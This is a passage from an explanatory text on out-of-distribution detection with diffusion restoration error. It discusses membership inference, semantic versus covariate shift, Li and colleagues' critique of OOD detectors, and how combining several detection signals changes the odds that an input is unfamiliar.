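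Both groups in such an experiment come from the same distribution, so an ideal OOD detector would treat them alike. Restoration error can separate them, so it partly measures whether the model has seen the exact input. Researchers should therefore not use training images as the familiar group when they test an OOD detector, because the AUROC would be too high.

*Membership Inference Attacks on Diffusion Models via Quantile Regression* (2023) sets a different error threshold for each image to separate memorised images from easy ones. A small model, trained on images that the diffusion model was not trained on, uses an image's appearance to predict its likely range of errors. A low error is expected for a plain image, but the same error on a detailed image suggests that it may have been in the training set. An OOD detector could use such a model to find errors that are unusually high for an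 image's level of detail. The predictions would be less reliable for OOD images, since the small model would have been trained only on familiar ones.

A new image can also get a low error because it lies between training images, like the number 0 between $-1$ and $+1$ in the earlier example. To account for this, Do and Alabi add a second term to their test, essentially the remaining variance that EigenScore uses to detect unfamiliar data.

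All these explanations assume that nobody chose the input to deceive the detector. An adversary who knows how the score works can look for unfamiliar inputs that score low.

### What a high error leaves open

A high error is also ambiguous, because an input can differ from familiar data in ways that do not matter. Researchers distinguish a *semantic shift*, such as a new class of object, from a *covariate shift*, which changes an input's appearance but not its correct label, as when images come from another hospital's scanner.

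A covariate shift can cause many alarms. Suppose familiar numbers come from $N(0,1)$ and the threshold flags the 5 per cent that are farthest from zero. If a new camera adds 1 to every number, the detector flags 17 per cent, although the scenes have not changed. Recalibrating with images from the new camera would bring the rate back to 5 per cent. But something new in the scenes could cause the same rise, and the score alone is not enough to identify the cause.

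A high restoration error does not show that another model will fail on the input. A classifier may correctly recognise a tumour in a scan from an unfamiliar machine and miss one in an ordinary scan. The restoration error does not depend on which features the classifier uses.

A detector can catch most unfamiliar inputs and still miss most of a classifier's mistakes. In the earlier example, suppose the classifier is wrong on all 100 unfamiliar inputs and on 5 per cent of the 9,900 familiar ones, which makes 595 mistakes. The detector flags 95 of the mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. If its false alarms are unrelated to the classifier's mistakes, it also flags about 25 of the 495 mistakes on familiar inputs. It therefore catches about 120 of the 595 mistakes, or about a fifth.

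### Is unfamiliarity the right target?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that most detectors do not measure whether an input comes from a different distribution. They mainly criticise detectors built on classifiers, which check whether an input's features are far from those of the training images or whether the classifier is unsure which known label to give. An unfamiliar input can have features close to those of the training images and still get a confident label. When the researchers trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and a detector based on feature distance had an AUROC of 0.537.

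A restoration model does not have this particular problem, because it has to learn more about an image than what separates one class from another. But Li and colleagues make a second argument that does apply to it. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is unfamiliar depend on the ratio

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{unfamiliar})}{p(x \mid \text{familiar})},$$

and a model of familiar data supplies only the denominator. To find out whether an input is likely to be unfamiliar, a tester also needs to know something about the numerator.

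Their example has familiar numbers from $N(0,1)$ and unfamiliar ones from $N(2,1)$. A model of the form $N(\mu,1)$ fits the familiar numbers best at $\mu = 0$, but detection improves as $\mu$ moves towards minus infinity. The same happens with restoration error. With noise of variance 1, the denoiser for $N(\mu,1)$ has an average error of $(x-\mu)^2/4 + 1/4$. At $\mu = 0$, the error is high for numbers far from zero on either side, and the AUROC is 0.86. With $\mu$ far below zero, the error is higher for larger numbers, and the AUROC rises to 0.92.

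The inaccurate model detects the unfamiliar numbers better only because they happen to lie on the right. If they came from $N(-2,1)$, the AUROC would still be 0.86 with the accurate model but would fall to 0.08 with the inaccurate one. Improving the model of familiar data therefore does not necessarily improve detection, and choosing the best detector requires assumptions about what is unfamiliar.

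Li and colleagues also found this conflict in trained models. When they made a model of image features fit familiar data less well, it got steadily better at detecting unfamiliar data. The training loss of a Diffusion Transformer, a large image generator, failed to detect unfamiliar images. That loss is a restoration error measured on the noise, so the result is directly relevant to the simplest restoration scores, but less relevant to detectors that use a perceptual distance or a second signal.

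Li and colleagues also question whether detection is the right goal. When an image is noisy or comes from a new scanner, users may prefer a model that still gives the right answer to one that flags the image. The two goals can conflict. When the team trained a classifier to give low-confidence predictions on a set of unfamiliar images, it detected most new classes better, but its accuracy on familiar classes with a changed appearance fell by more than 10 per cent.

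A score that can't settle the question alone can still be useful when combined with other signals. In the example with 10,000 inputs, the odds that an input is unfamiliar are 1 to 99 before the test. An alarm is 19 times as likely for an unfamiliar input as for a familiar one, so it raises the odds to 19 to 99, a probability of 16 per cent. If a second detector has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, two alarms raise the probability to 78 per cent. A restoration score could be combined with a check of the camera's settings, a classifier's confidence and a person's judgement.

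Combining signals helps more when they fail on different inputs. A second restoration score that also gives low errors to plain images would mostly fail on the same inputs as the first. Li and colleagues found that adding a feature-based score to a confidence-based one helped with some models and datasets but gave no clear advantage with others. DUO's two signals complement each other better, though not on every pair of image sets.

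The reply also leaves part of the objection unanswered. A tester cannot estimate the 95 per cent in the example from familiar data, and so cannot calculate how much an alarm should raise the odds that an input is unfamiliar without having unfamiliar inputs to test. The calibration set shows only how rarely a familiar input scores that high.
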